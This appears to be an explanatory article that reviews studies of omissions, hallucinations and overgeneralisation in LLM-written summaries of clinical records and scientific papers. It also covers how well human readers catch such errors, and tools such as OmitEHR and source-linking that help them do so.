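A short summary has to leave facts out, even when the model has read everything. In the Dutch study, the AI summaries averaged 124 words and ranged from 68 to 176. The doctors' summaries averaged 204 and ranged from 40 to 966, presumably because some patients' stays were much more complicated than others. The software would have allowed thousands of words, so the AI summaries' narrow range must have come from the prompt or the model's tendencies.

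The study compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025. Two of the eight participating clinicians independently rated each pair without knowing which summary was the AI's. They also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use.

| | AI (GPT-4o) | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, median out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
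| Conciseness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Trusted by one reviewer | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Trusted by neither | 3.1% | 0% |

The AI and doctors' summaries did not differ in total score, but 43 of the AI summaries had at least one reviewer who did not trust them, compared with 13 of the doctors'. Reviewers may have recognised the AI's style and marked it down. Omissions are also a likely reason, since 20 AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the course of the illness, nine the care plan and five the diagnosis.

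The reviewers did not have the patients' full records, so they could spot an omission only if the other summary contained the fact or the gap was obvious. The finding that the two summaries were equally correct is weak for the same reason. The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they could hardly have recognised a plausible one without the records.

### The same notes for both writers

Christopher Williams, who led the emergency department study, also led a comparison in which reviewers did have the notes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) used 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo summarised all the notes from each stay except those about the discharge itself. For each stay, two hospital doctors then checked GPT-4 Turbo's summary and the original doctor's summary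 against the same notes, without knowing which was which.

| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

GPT-4 Turbo left out twice as many important facts as the doctors did. The model's input limit cannot explain this, because the researchers chose only hospital stays whose notes fit within it. The small difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance, and some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true facts that nobody had written down earlier.

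The reviewers also scored each error for the harm it could do. Eleven errors could cause permanent harm or worse, and ten of them were omissions, five by the model and five by doctors. The doctors made half as many omissions as the model overall, so a larger share of theirs were serious, although ten cases are too few to establish a real difference. The reviewers thought the AI summaries as a whole could do more harm, scoring them an average of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the doctors' summaries. Both averages are below the score for mild, temporary distress.

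Despite the omissions, the reviewers had no clear preference. They scored the AI summaries 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the doctors' 3.77, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They found the AI summaries less comprehensive but more concise and coherent.

The 2024 preprint concluded that LLMs could draft summaries comparable in quality and safety to doctors'. The published version, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, is more cautious and recommends using the LLM drafts "after human review". The reviewer would have to read the notes as well as the draft to catch omissions.

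### Learning what matters from old summaries

Software might do some of the reading needed to find omissions. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier program, Embed-KDECheck, that flags parts of a source the summary doesn't cover. It takes little computing power but doesn't measure how important each part is, so it could flag a patient's bunions as readily as their kidney transplant.

OmitEHR learns what is important from summaries that doctors wrote before LLMs were in wide use. Lin and colleagues took the records of 5,000 hospital stays, containing 2.9 million sentences, along with the doctor's account of each stay. The program works in four steps:

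1. During training, an LLM labels every sentence in the old records according to whether the doctor's summary included its content directly, indirectly or not at all. About 6% were direct, 31% indirect and 64% neither.
2. A smaller model learns to predict these labels from the sentence's wording, its position, how often the notes repeat it and the sentences around it.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks all the sentences in the record by how likely a doctor would be to include them, and keeps the top 100.
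4. An LLM checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100. The program lists the ones it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

When OmitEHR compared a sentence that a doctor had used with one that the doctor had not, it ranked the used sentence higher 83% of the time. An LLM that scored importance directly did so 81% of the time. Ranking sentences by position alone was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so doctors evidently don't take their material from just one part of the record.

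In the review of 25 stays, the clinicians checked the top ten suggestions per summary from OmitEHR and the top ten from a system that used an LLM to judge importance. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten and 3.3 of the other system's. Both clinicians confirmed 2.8 of OmitEHR's and 0.7 of the other system's. The top suggestion from each system was about equally good, so OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked suggestions. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, which is cheap enough for a hospital to run it on every patient.

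The 5.6 is a count of sentences, and two sentences can report the same missing fact, so the number of missing facts may be lower. It could also be higher, because the program found about 25 possible omissions per summary and the clinicians saw only ten. The clinicians also had background notes, written by an LLM, to help them with patients they didn't know, and these notes may have made some of the possible omissions seem more important. Lin and colleagues didn't add any clearly unimportant sentences as a check, so we don't know how readily the clinicians would have confirmed those.

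OmitEHR will miss some omissions because it checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences. On test records, these included about half of the sentences whose content doctors had used. Many of the others probably repeated facts that were already included, but a fact that appears once, in an unusual form, could easily fall outside the top 100.

### What people leave out

Doctors' summaries also have omissions, and those in San Francisco averaged nearly one each. Williams and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of hospital doctors said they were too busy to prepare high-quality discharge summaries. The Wikipedia contributors left out more than a fifth of the chapters in the novels they summarized, although a plot summary often doesn't need every chapter.

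In Seoul, Song and colleagues found 6 omissions in the 50 AI drafts and looked for the same items in the notes that the six doctors had written by hand. In 21 of those 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items weren't very important. They may be right, but busy people can all skip the same important thing, and the model had learned from notes by doctors at the same hospital. A better test would have been to ask the doctors who later treated the patients whether they had needed the missing items.

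OmitEHR does not show whether AI summaries omit more than doctors' do. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all 25 summaries in the review, and Lin and colleagues did not report a similar review of the doctors' summaries of the same stays. If the doctors' summaries also had five or six omissions each, the AI's would be no worse. A comparison that relied on the program would tend to favour the doctors, because the program learned from doctors what to look for. The clinicians would therefore need to search at least some of the records themselves.

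## Findings stated more broadly than in the source

A summary can also make a limited finding sound general by leaving out only a few words, such as "in this trial" or "some patients". This overgeneralisation can happen even when every name and number in the summary is right. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. They also compared some of the AI summaries with summaries by experts.

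### Three ways to broaden a claim

Suppose that in a six-week trial, 60% of night-shift nurses who took a short nap felt less tired at the end of their shifts, compared with 45% of those who didn't nap. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes a summary might make to such a result.

| Change | The result after the change | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| From a quantified group to a whole category | Night-shift nurses feel less tired when they nap. | Four in ten nurses who napped felt no less tired, and many who didn't nap felt better anyway. |
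| From past to present tense | Of night-shift nurses who nap, 60% feel less tired. | The figure describes one group of nurses over six weeks. |
| From description to recommendation | Hospitals should let night-shift nurses nap. | The trial didn't look at staffing, cost or patients' safety. |

Linguists call the first rewritten sentence a generic. It describes a whole category without a number or a word like "some" or "most", so it could mean that nearly all nurses benefit or only that many do.

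The coders marked a text as broad if its conclusions contained a generic, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so the coding depended mostly on tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense with every prompt.

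Changing a finding from past to present tense can be trivial. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which would mislead few readers. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper lists both as changes of tense, but the second summary also makes a much worse change, from an association to a cause.

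### Ten models, two hundred abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee took 25 research abstracts from each of eight journals, counting back from December 2023. Four of the journals were medical, such as the *Lancet*, and four covered science more widely, such as *Nature*. They tested four models in a first round that began in 2024 and six newer ones in March 2025. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles.

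Of the three main prompts, the first only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Two experts coded the texts. A third researcher, who didn't know where the summaries came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement corrected for chance was between 0.79 and 0.95. The two main coders apparently weren't blinded, but coding tense leaves less room for bias than scoring quality would.

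The table shows the number of broad conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. The last column is based on a statistical model that covers all the abstracts and conditions.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy prompt | Significantly broader than the abstracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 | Yes |
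| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – | Yes |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – | No |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – | Borderline |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – | No |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 | Yes |

The percentages that Peters and Chin-Yee emphasise are net figures:

**Net overgeneralisation** = (summaries with a broad conclusion − sources with one) ÷ all sources

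The figure for ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt is (65 − 20) ÷ 100, or 45%. The highest is 73%, for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt.

Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. These errors largely cancel out in the net score, so its near-zero result doesn't mean that it reproduced every conclusion faithfully.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models wrote summaries significantly broader than the abstracts. They include ChatGPT-4.5, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they set to allow for multiple tests, so five would be more accurate. They also recommend Claude because the summaries from its three versions did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The recommendation is reasonable for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41, so there is little reason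 to put these two in different categories.

The claim that newer models are worse holds for only some of them. Newer Llama models did worse, and Claude's count of broad summaries rose from 19 to 31 to 40. But with the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek each wrote fewer broad summaries than GPT-4 Turbo.

Nearly all the broadening happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, so the models could add one to only 12. With the simple prompt, the four older models each wrote between 83 and 91 broad summaries of these abstracts (the totals minus the medical results). Scientists outside medicine evidently make broad claims often, and a faithful summary will repeat them.

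### Why 4.85 does not mean five times as many

For the 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts condense new research for doctors. The AI summaries were significantly broader than the articles, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

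The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p is the share of summaries with a broad conclusion, then:

**Odds ratio** = [p(AI) ÷ (1 − p(AI))] ÷ [p(experts) ÷ (1 − p(experts))]

If 40 of the 100 expert summaries had been broad, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to about 76 broad AI summaries in 100. That is a big difference, but it is less than twice as many, and five times as many would be an impossible 200 in 100. If only 10 of the expert summaries had been broad, the same odds ratio would imply about 35 broad AI summaries, or 3.5 times as many. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes the chatbots as nearly five times as likely to produce broad generalisations, which most people would take to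 mean five times as many.

The 4.85 also averages very different results from a few OpenAI models and DeepSeek. Against the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, between 3 and 6.5 for three runs of ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which did best on the abstracts, was not in this comparison, and including it would probably have lowered the average.

### Asking for accuracy, and turning down the randomness

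Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely overall, with odds 1.9 times as high as with the simple prompt. DeepSeek's broad summaries rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, though they warn against treating LLMs as if they had human minds. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt changed the length of the summaries. A summary counts as broad if it contains even one broad sentence, so longer summaries are more likely to count, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

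Temperature, the setting for how randomly the software picks tokens, made a larger difference. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. A model that wrote broad conclusions 60% of the time at 0.7 would do so about 26% of the time at 0. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature, so this finding is mainly useful to organisations that build their own tools.

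### Whether the broader claim is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the coding doesn't assess whether the broader claim is reasonable. If ten earlier trials had found that naps help night-shift nurses, "night-shift nurses feel less tired when they nap" might be a fair statement of what researchers know. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many broad claims are justified and say they did not try to judge this. They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what its authors claimed, and that those authors may have held back because they lacked the evidence to go further.

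This reply works for most professional uses because a doctor who reads that a drug "is safe and effective" will assume that the trial showed this. True additions can mislead for the same reason.

Grawitch also points out that an abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and that authors are much less cautious in their discussion sections. The test with full articles partly answers this objection, because the odds of a broad conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles.

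A summary for the public can use plain language without turning a study's result into a general claim in the present tense. ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?* reports that GPT-4's summaries of papers used more common words than the researchers' own, such as "job" for "occupation", and improved the public's understanding. Replacing "occupation" with "job" doesn't broaden a claim. "In this trial, most nurses who napped felt less tired" is also plain English, and it stays within the result.

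Past-tense wording may do less than one would hope to stop lay readers from overgeneralising, though. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". On a 5-point scale, people rated generics 0.36 points more generalisable than past-tense versions, after adjusting for group. But laypeople still thought the past-tense claims applied widely, much more so than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Changing "was" to "is" may therefore alter a lay reader's beliefs less than the 2025 coding implies, and making models write in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, is only a partial remedy.

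Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge a different weakness in the comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*, which is written by experts for experts. University press officers, who have reasons to make findings sound exciting, might overgeneralise far more often. The odds ratio shows that some LLMs fall short of careful specialists, but not how they compare with the people who write most science news.

### Association turned into cause

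Journalists on the press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, write short summaries of new papers for reporters. In a less formal test, they spent a year from December 2023 having ChatGPT Plus summarise papers they had already covered, using three prompts, one of them based on the team's own template. Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards.

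Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports that ChatGPT called results "groundbreaking" or "novel" unless the prompt discouraged this. The writer of each human summary also scored the AI versions from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.26 for whether a summary would fit in with the team's own and 2.14 for whether it was compelling.

One paper found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia that disappeared in adulthood, but ChatGPT's headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt says in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* that confusion between correlation and cause came up a few times. She adds that an editor would have had to read the study and its methods to catch this error, which would have added to her workload.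 Her view of the workload, like the ASIC assessors' remarks, is an experienced person's opinion, and nobody timed the work.

The scores are weak evidence because the writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's and which were their own, and had an obvious interest in not losing their jobs to ChatGPT. Eisenstadt defends the design by saying that only someone who knows the paper will notice that a summary fails to mention the sample size or that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to use these judges, but they could have judged unlabelled summaries by other people. Nasni Consultants' *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* quotes the team's caveat that the findings are specific to ChatGPT Plus and the team's style. The schizophrenia headline, however, misstates what the study showed, which is not a matter of taste. Counting present-tense verbs would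 not distinguish it from the sentence about coffee.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that LLMs learned the habit from people. Scientists often generalise beyond their samples, and so do the journalists who report on them, so the training data contain many sentences such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Scientific writing may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs arrived, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with researchers using LLMs to write their abstracts, but doesn't prove it.

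Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that later training adds to the problem. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful. As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. One model is very little evidence, and a better test would compare the same model's summaries before and after this stage of training.

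A third proposal is that LLMs rate generic claims as unusually credible. In the 2026 study, Peters and colleagues also put their questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.69 points more credible. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 points less credible than laypeople did.

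This explains little by itself, because the models gave every wording higher credibility ratings than laypeople did. Their ratings of how widely a finding applies exceeded laypeople's by more for past-tense claims than for generics. So the ratings show that these models are credulous about science, but not that they are especially credulous about generics.

Better evidence comes from a survey question about which wording best reports a statistically significant, medium-sized result. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. DeepSeek chose it only 4% of the time, although an earlier DeepSeek model had been one of the worst for overgeneralising. Either DeepSeek had changed, or a model's answer to a survey question is a poor guide to how it writes summaries. Peters and colleagues say only that the two may be linked.

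### Models from 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2025 study using models from 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. But Grawitch tested only one article and calls the test anecdotal.

The closest large study measured certainty, which is related to breadth but distinct from it. A claim can become broader without becoming more certain, as when "naps may help these nurses" becomes "naps may help nurses." In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as if for the *New York Times*. An LLM judge then decided which version sounded more certain. The table shows the results for the largest model tested from each company.

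| Model | Rewrites that sounded more certain | Rewrites that sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 made claims more cautious twice as often as it made them bolder, so not every new model tends to exaggerate. Gemini 3.5 Flash exaggerated in half of its rewrites. The request for a newspaper style may explain some of this. Human writers changed the certainty in 23.9% of their news versions of the same findings, although they had not been given the same task.

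Belem and colleagues also tested smaller models on 500 whole abstracts, in tasks that included summarising. The models raised the certainty of a claim 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Working from whole abstracts is closer to ordinary use, but the researchers had not fully checked the judge against human raters for longer texts.

They found no meaningful correlation between how strongly a model supported a claim and whether it made the claim sound more certain, which counts against the earlier explanation that models exaggerate because they find the science convincing. They also found that a temperature of 0, which had reduced overgeneralisation in the 2025 study, increased the distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies measured different things in different models, but an organisation shouldn't assume that a low temperature will make its summaries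 more cautious.

Specific instructions helped more than the general request for accuracy had in 2025. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. For a cautious summary, it therefore helps to ask the model to keep words like "may", and probably also the details of who took part, but some of these are still likely to go missing.

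## Whether readers notice the errors

The argument that AI summaries add work assumes that readers can't find the errors without going back to the source. Readers differ in what they can check a summary against. Someone who attended a meeting can check the minutes against memory, and an official with the submission open can look things up. A manager who received only the summary has to rely on general knowledge and on whether the text makes sense.

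| The reader | Notices a false statement | Notices an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the source already | If the reader's memory is clear, and the summary doesn't change it | If the reader remembers the missing fact |
| Has the source at hand | After looking up the passage, or after searching the whole source if the statement is an invention | After reading the whole source |
| Has only the summary | If it conflicts with another statement or with what the reader knows | If the reader expected to see the fact |

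A careful reader can suspect an overgeneralisation without seeing the source. "Nurses feel less tired when they nap" sounds too sweeping, but the reader needs the source to find out which nurses the researchers studied.

### With only the summary

ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026), a news article about a memory experiment, contains an error that a reader can catch unaided. It states that everyone who read a flawed summary misremembered the flawed detail, but also that 44.8% remembered it correctly. A second error, in the article's opening, is harder to spot because the text attributes the false detail to ChatGPT and Gemini, although the researchers had added it to the summary on purpose.

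A change of emphasis is even harder to notice, because every statement in the summary can be true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment where people read either product reviews or LLM summaries of reviews. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the reviews and in 84% after reading the summaries. The researchers concluded that even subtle changes in framing can distort a buyer's judgement.

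Distrusting AI summaries does little to protect readers from being influenced by them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as more influential. Being influenced by an accurate summary is not a mistake, but these readers did not realise how much the summaries had affected them.

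### Remembering a road sign

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether people notice a false statement about something they have seen. Their two 25-second animated videos each show a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The only meaningful difference between the videos is the sign at the junction, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign (a give-way sign in Britain) in the other.

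In the first part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each video five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) adds that each summary contained between 7 and 21 errors and that 60% included things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians.

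These rates are weak evidence about summaries of text. Models often process a video as a sample of still images, so a brief collision could fall between two of them. The prompt also required at least 300 words about 25 seconds of video while forbidding speculation, a combination that encourages padding. Padding can't explain the missing collision, but it may explain some of the invented traffic.

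In the second part, people watched one of the videos and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and then answer 12 two-choice questions. The important question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among the 328 people analyzed, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary answered it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign.

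Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. People who receive wrong information after an event tend to remember it as part of the event. SmarterArticles traces the research to 1974, when Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns introduced the stop and yield signs in 1978, in experiments with 1,242 people.

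Sim and colleagues gave people the wrong information just before the test, when the 1978 experiments found it had a larger effect. A misleading summary read weeks before anyone needs the facts might do less damage. Sim and colleagues also had no group that read nothing about the sign. An accurate summary reminds people of the right answer, so part of the gap of 39 percentage points may come from that help rather than from harm done by the misleading summary.

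The test also cannot distinguish a changed memory from a forgotten one. Some people may never have noticed the sign and trusted the summary instead. The error gets through in all of these cases, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone relying on the reader to catch errors.

The researchers created the errors in the misleading summaries by taking AI summaries, removing the sentences about the sign and inserting AI-written text about the other sign. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one plausible false detail in a summary, but not how often real summaries have this effect. Viewers would probably notice the models' most striking failure, leaving out the collision, because few people who have watched a car hit a pedestrian would accept an account without it, but the study did not test this.

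*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that readers who were told an AI had written the summary accepted the wrong sign as often as readers who thought a person had written it. People who trusted AI less did no better.

An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that people who read a misleading AI summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed what they had read with a misleading chatbot had more false memories than those who read the misleading summary.

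Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, did find clear damage, and their source was a text. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident. The researchers also tested two safeguards, having people actively look for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. They call these "largely effective" in the preprint of the paper, but describe the protection as partial in a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*

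The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Utah requires police officers to certify that they have checked AI-written reports for accuracy. An officer who reads the draft before checking it from memory may partly be remembering the draft rather than the event. Watching the footage again would avoid this, but it takes time.

People who were present at a conversation catch some of the errors in its summary. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of the 141 who used AI to write up consultations said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. The survey could not count errors that the doctors missed.

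### Planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in a text and count how many people miss. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each flawed draft was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to epocrates.

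In a survey of the same doctors, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. This fits the idea that trust makes people check less, but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't vary how much the doctors trusted the drafts or how much time they had.

The drafts were replies rather than summaries, and four errors are a small sample. The researchers also judged the doctors by their edits, so a doctor who noticed a problem but thought it too small to fix would count as having missed it. Even so, experienced doctors doing a familiar task, with the patient's message in front of them, left most of the errors uncorrected.

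### Automation bias

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no prompt. A reader of summaries might repeat a false statement, or never ask about a fact the summary left out.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

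| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A false date in a summary should be easier to reject, because a reader can check it against the source, whereas rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement. Results also vary between tasks. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in only about a quarter of cases.

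According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. Better summaries could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, because readers who rarely find anything wrong will stop looking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check. If this applies to summaries, people will check them least when the source is long, which is also when they most want a summary.

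Not every study finds that people follow the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors' notes from consultations with the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart from notes written without it, so the doctors evidently didn't copy its text wholesale. But they also saw the patients themselves, and the researchers didn't plant errors to test whether the doctors would notice them.

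Careful review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often words that make no sense in their sentence, which a reviewer can see at once, whereas LLM errors tend to read well.

### Links to the source

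Software can help a reader by linking each statement in a summary to the passage behind it. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built such a tool with GPT-4, which worked in three steps:

1. It summarised a medical note.
2. It split the summary into claims.
3. It matched each claim to a passage in the note.

When a reader points at a claim, the software highlights the matching passage in the note. If it highlights nothing, the claim may have no basis in the note.

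Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, answered eight questions about notes and their summaries. They had the links for half of the questions and could read the note for all of them. Four of the questions concerned hallucinations that GPT-4 had actually produced. People answered these correctly 5 times out of 40 (12.5%) without links and 28 times out of 40 (70%) with them. They also answered significantly faster with links.

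The questions were hard, because each had five options and people had to select every correct one. But people without links got 75% right on similar questions about summaries that experts had verified. The low score of 12.5% was therefore mainly due to the hallucinations, which most readers missed even though the source was beside the summary.

The links probably helped readers more in this test than they would at work. Each question directed the reader to the part of the summary that contained the hallucination, but someone reading at work has no such hint and may never point at the incorrect sentence. The notes were also short, at around 300 words.

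Experts checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. They took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary with its links and propose corrections. Links make it quick to look up one doubtful claim, but verifying every claim can still take much longer than reading the note.

Highlighting can also create false confidence. *HoT* (2025) had LLMs mark the facts in a question that supported their answers, then asked people whether the answers were right. The highlights helped people judge faster and recognise correct answers, but also tended to make them believe wrong ones. A highlighted passage can look like evidence even if it doesn't support the answer, and a hurried reader may check only that a highlight is there.

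### Links and missing facts

Links and page numbers can't lead a reader to a fact that the summary leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports a trial of AI summaries for new breast surgery patients. Staff scored the citations 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85% of 62 cases, but gave the summaries negative scores for omissions in 45%.

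Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool gives readers some help in finding omissions. They can hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted passages unmarked. A reader could check those in a 300-word note in a minute or so. But nearly all of the record of a long hospital stay would be unmarked, and the reader would need a program such as OmitEHR to rank the missing sentences by importance.

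Even for false statements, links to the source help only if developers provide them. The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews did not include references to the transcript.

### A second model as checker

Another option is to have an LLM compare the summary with the source. *Factored Verification* (2023) was an early method of this kind. It estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, then multiplies the estimates to score the whole summary:

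**P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)**

If a summary has 20 claims and each is independently 98% likely to be supported, the chance that all of them are supported is only about 67%. A list of the least certain claims is more useful than that overall figure to someone who has to correct the text.

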